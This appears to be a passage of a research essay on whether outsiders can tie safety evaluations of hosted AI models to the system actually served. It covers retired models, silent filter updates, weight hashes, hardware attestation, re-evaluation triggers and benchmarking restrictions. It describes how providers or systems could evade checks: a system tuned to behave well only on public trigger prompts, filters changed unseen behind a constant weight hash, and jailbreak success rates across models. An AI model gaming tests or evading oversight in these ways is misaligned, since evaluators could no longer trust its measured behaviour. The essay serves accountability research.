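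Even so, saved responses can be enough to overturn a conclusion. Sarkar examined seven claims and assumptions from the original study, and only one remained strongly supported. In one check, Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts and recalculated the models' consistency ranking. The last-place model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the leader stayed first in only 68%, so the data could identify only the least consistent model.

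A provider's recommended replacement is not a substitute for the retired model. Ku and Siddiqui compared saved decisions from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq had recommended as its replacement, on 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. The models gave different decisions in 19 cases (38%), and in 18 of those the replacement declined a case that the older model had approved.

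Some of that difference may come from the settings, because the older model was limited to 120 output tokens and the replacement to 900. The cases also did not measure refusals of harmful requests. Still, a laboratory that tested only the replacement would have learned little about how the older model decided individual cases.

Jailbreak scores can also change from one model generation to the next. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models with the same judge and found that attack success rates were generally lower on newer models. This could reflect better safety training, but some smaller models scored low because they could not follow the attack's complicated instructions and produced irrelevant or incoherent text. A score on a successor is therefore a new result and does not confirm or refute the old model's score.

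Researchers usually have time to prepare before a model is retired. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and five of its recent announcements gave between 60 and 114 days. Anyone with an important result on that model can use the time to repeat the main test, collect several responses per request and send any variations that reviewers might later ask about. This is best done soon after the announcement, before other teams' requests fill the queue.

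## What only model providers can supply

A tester can log every request to a hosted model and still not know whether the answers came from the system described in the provider's safety report. The provider supplies the returned model name, the version date and any backend identifier. The tester can check whether these agree with one another, but can't compare them with the weights, system prompt and filters on the provider's servers.

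Researchers can't rely on a model's own statements to learn whether hidden instructions were added to its prompt. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to one named model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt, while no refusal on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer between the user and the model may have added it. Only the companies running the servers could find out which.

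In late December 2025, xAI's Grok was reported to be able to generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later released as the fix. Regulators and other outsiders therefore can't tie a later test of Grok to either version.

### The chain of custody

A hosted model's chain of custody links a published safety evaluation to the system that answers requests, much as a chain of custody in a criminal case shows that the item in court is the one the police collected. Abraham and Bucknall look for a connection between the identifier that the API returns, the version that the safety report tested and the content policy that governed that version.

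The Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine developers with their own APIs and seven hosting companies. It has 29 questions for developers, on subjects such as version names, retirement dates and safety reports, and four more for hosts. Only public documents and ordinary API responses count as evidence.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
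| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| Names the evaluated version by a fixed API identifier | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to particular versions | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer that names the version it evaluated, and it does so only for some results. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so readers can't attribute those scores to the released model.

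The zero for content policies is a particular problem for refusal studies. If a model starts answering requests it used to decline, its safeguards may have weakened, or the developer may have decided to allow those requests. A policy tied to a model version would help a tester tell which had happened.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Because the co-author did not score the companies separately, another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The zeros in the table are probably more reliable, because the team searched for counterexamples before accepting them. A company with a low score discloses little but may keep complete records internally.

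*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar result for seven developers and six hosts, none of which met its full chain-of-custody criterion. The paper also reports small tests, including a comparison of endpoints serving DeepSeek V3 and a series of deterministic requests over 30 days. The tests showed that behaviour could vary with the host and over time, but they could not identify the cause because no public record tied the served systems to an evaluated version.

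The agreement between these two studies is only modest confirmation, because they use the same vocabulary and the same kind of public documents, probably from many of the same companies.

### Why a weight hash misses a changed filter

The developer of a closed model could publish a content hash of its weights. Outsiders couldn't compute the hash, but an auditor with access to the weights could later use it to check that the developer had not replaced them.

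The hash would depend only on the bytes in the weight files. A safety filter is usually a separate program or classifier, so a provider can change it without altering the weights. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 200 harmful requests and the model refuses another 120, for a refusal rate of 80%. If the provider relaxes the filter so that it blocks only 10, and the model answers the 30 that now get through, the refusal rate falls to 65% while the weight hash stays the same.

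To cover the whole served system, the provider would also have to identify the versions of the system prompt, filters, chat template and serving software. Separate identifiers would be more useful than a combined one because a tester could see, for example, that the filter had changed but the weights had not. A combined identifier such as OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` can change many times without indicating which part is different.

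### What providers could publish now

| Remedy | What it gives a tester | Cost to the provider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained snapshots | A chance to rerun the test on the same weights | Hardware for a model with few customers | Changes to filters and serving software |
| Dated behaviour changelog | Dates on which to split or repeat a run | Staff time, and perhaps some hints for attackers | Changes that the provider leaves out |
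| Content-hashed versions | A name that belongs to one set of files | Keeping old versions available | Whether the server really runs those files |
| Disclosed precision | One more setting to match | Very little | Every other component |
| Signed attestation | Evidence that particular code and weights produced a response | Special hardware, engineering and code review | Anything outside the secure hardware |

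The easiest step, which is not in the table, would be to include the exact API name of the tested version in a safety report. This would take one line and let other laboratories know which model to request, though it would prove nothing about the server.

A provider could store a model snapshot without offering it to every customer, and load the weights for a few days when researchers needed to repeat an important result. Storing the weights takes far fewer resources than reserving processors to run them. The provider would also have to keep the filters used with those weights, or the old weights would run inside a new system.

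Keeping old filters is technically possible. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform on which engineers never modify a released filter version. They add a new version beside it, and a central program sends each customer's requests to the appropriate one. The platform is designed this way to allow gradual releases and quick reversals, but it could also let a tester repeat last year's experiment with last year's filter.

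Eight of the nine developers on the Scorecard already have changelogs, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. The changelogs record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Outsiders can partly check a changelog against their own monitoring. If results on a sentinel set shift suddenly on a date with no entry, that suggests the changelog is incomplete or another company on the route changed something.

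Replicate is the working example of content hashes, and it keeps old versions available under their hashes. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match a hash. Abraham and Bucknall therefore overstate what a hash can do when they write that an evaluator who recorded one can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical.

The Scorecard's totals don't reflect this difference between hosts. Replicate gets three points out of four, the same as Azure, Bedrock and Google's Vertex, although those three have no equivalent to Replicate's hashes.

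Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts to disclose numerical precision for each model. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the others could too but have chosen not to. Their conclusion is convincing for precision, which a host can state once for each deployment, but less so for routing, which may change from one request to the next and would need a field in every response.

### Proof from secure hardware

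All the remedies so far rely on the provider's word. Signed attestation relies on hardware instead. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In the arrangement that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, a provider would run the model there:

1. The hardware records a hash of the software that starts in the isolated area, and the provider commits to the weights and serving configuration.
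2. The hardware issues a signed report that ties this configuration to a signing key.
3. The isolated area uses the key to sign each response.
4. The tester checks the signatures and compares the configuration with the one in the safety evaluation.

Changing a filter would change the attestation report if the filter were part of the recorded configuration. If the filter ran on another machine, the report could stay the same, so the provider has to state exactly which components the attestation covers.

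*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to the evaluation. The secure hardware runs the safety test and signs a statement linking the model's hash, the audit and the result. When the provider later loads a model to serve customers, the hardware compares its hash with the signed one and stops if they differ. Each customer can then receive evidence linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the response, which is close to a complete chain of custody.

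In one version of this procedure, the auditor runs the audit on a compressed copy of the model and treats the result as an approximation for the full model. Compression may change refusal rates, so the auditor would need to check the approximation for each model.

A different paper with almost the same name, *Attestable Audit* (2026), considers a model whose weights are secret but whose server code is open source. The server computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and includes that hash in the hardware's signed evidence. Outsiders can trust the hash because they can read the code that computed it. A certificate then connects the hash to a benchmark score. This approach would be difficult for a company that also wants to keep its serving code secret.

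Attestation still requires some trust. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. They also write that the key-management infrastructure it needs at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI. As an alternative, researchers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider prove that it used a model with a certain hash without revealing the model.

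*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's use of secure hardware to test a Gemini Flash Lite model without letting the evaluators see the weights or Google see the prompts. This would help jailbreak researchers, who normally reveal their private prompts to the provider by sending them. But the announcement does not claim to show that the same model answers requests to the public API, so the pilot did not supply a chain of custody.

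MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives more detail on the pilot's limits. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because some of it was Google's proprietary code. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so a sceptic would still have had to trust Google. The pilot's technical report put the computing overhead below 5%, based on measurements of Nvidia's H100 processor, and said the main burden was legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on a single processor, and the team next aims to use clusters. Google and its partners published no safety score.

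The pilot is still a large advance on a 2024 trial, which used the old, small GPT-2 in place of a frontier model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity benchmark. Legal duties may give companies a reason to go further. Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already give qualified evaluators adequate access. As MINT Research describes them, neither rule requires proof that the audited model is the one customers use.

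### When an update should trigger a new evaluation

Even a complete chain of custody would cover a model only until its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. A good refusal rate before an update therefore doesn't guarantee a good one afterwards, and someone has to decide which updates require a new test.

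Current rules use terms such as "material change" but rarely define them by behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change on a benchmark or in refusals on a fixed set of prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
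| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or another part of the service | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would probably help replicators most, because it would give them the date of every filter change, including changes too small for an outside test to detect.

Thresholds for the other two are hard to set. In another invented example, a trigger fires when the refusal rate on 200 fixed prompts moves by at least five points, with one response per prompt before and after the update. If the average variance within a prompt is 0.06, as in the earlier sampling example, chance alone would set off the trigger after about one in 20 updates that don't change refusal behavior. Collecting five responses per prompt would make these false alarms very rare, but would require five times as much sampling.

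A provider could also tune its system to behave well on the trigger's prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changed. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly suggest that outside monitors publish some of their prompts and rotate the rest in secret. If only the secret prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

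### The providers' case

When a new jailbreak is spreading, a provider should change its system quickly rather than spend weeks repeating every safety test first. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* describes full checks of new detection components as long and expensive, and the platform it presents lets engineers release urgent patches separately.

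This is a strong argument against requiring approval before every change, but not against recording the change afterwards. A provider could patch the filter immediately, give the new version a number and publish the date within a few days.

To manage capacity, companies move traffic between groups of machines, release updates to some customers first and run different configurations in different regions. Ristea and Mavroudis treat all this as normal operation, not deception. A single public version number might be misleading, because two customers could receive different systems on the same day. An identifier in each response would work better.

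Providers also have to keep some details of their filters secret. A description of what a filter looks for could help someone avoid it, and even a note that a provider has strengthened its defence against one kind of attack might reveal an earlier weakness. A version number and a date reveal much less, so the provider could publish those and give the full description to an auditor.

Keeping an old model available occupies hardware and may also create a security risk. The old system may contain a jailbreak that the current one blocks, and public access would let attackers keep using it. Limiting access to approved researchers would reduce the danger, but the provider would then decide who could check its results unless an independent body chose the researchers.

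Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist fixed triggers because these would raise compliance costs and expose companies to more audits. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Such rules can therefore work in technical industries, but AI services may change far more often than an approved drug, so a light disclosure rule is more practical than a full evaluation after each change.

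### Terms of service that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders can check a provider's claims only if they are allowed to test the system. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms do so explicitly, by prohibiting use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they might apply to benchmarking.

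A university lab that measures refusals is not obviously building a competing product, so the count of six may overstate the legal barrier. The uncertainty could still discourage researchers who can't afford a dispute. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", even though it discloses more about precision than the others.

The paper's example of enforcement is Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025. According to press reports cited in the paper, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies are direct competitors, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic study.

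Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

If researchers had to notify the provider before a test, the provider could recognise the traffic and treat it differently, so notifying it after data collection would be safer. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude auditors who charge for their work.

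Jailbreak researchers would also need protection that covers harmful prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues avoided such prompts on Claude because of the provider's terms, and permission to benchmark might not have changed that. The protection would have to cover researchers' accounts too, because an automated suspension can end a study before anyone considers whether the research was legal.
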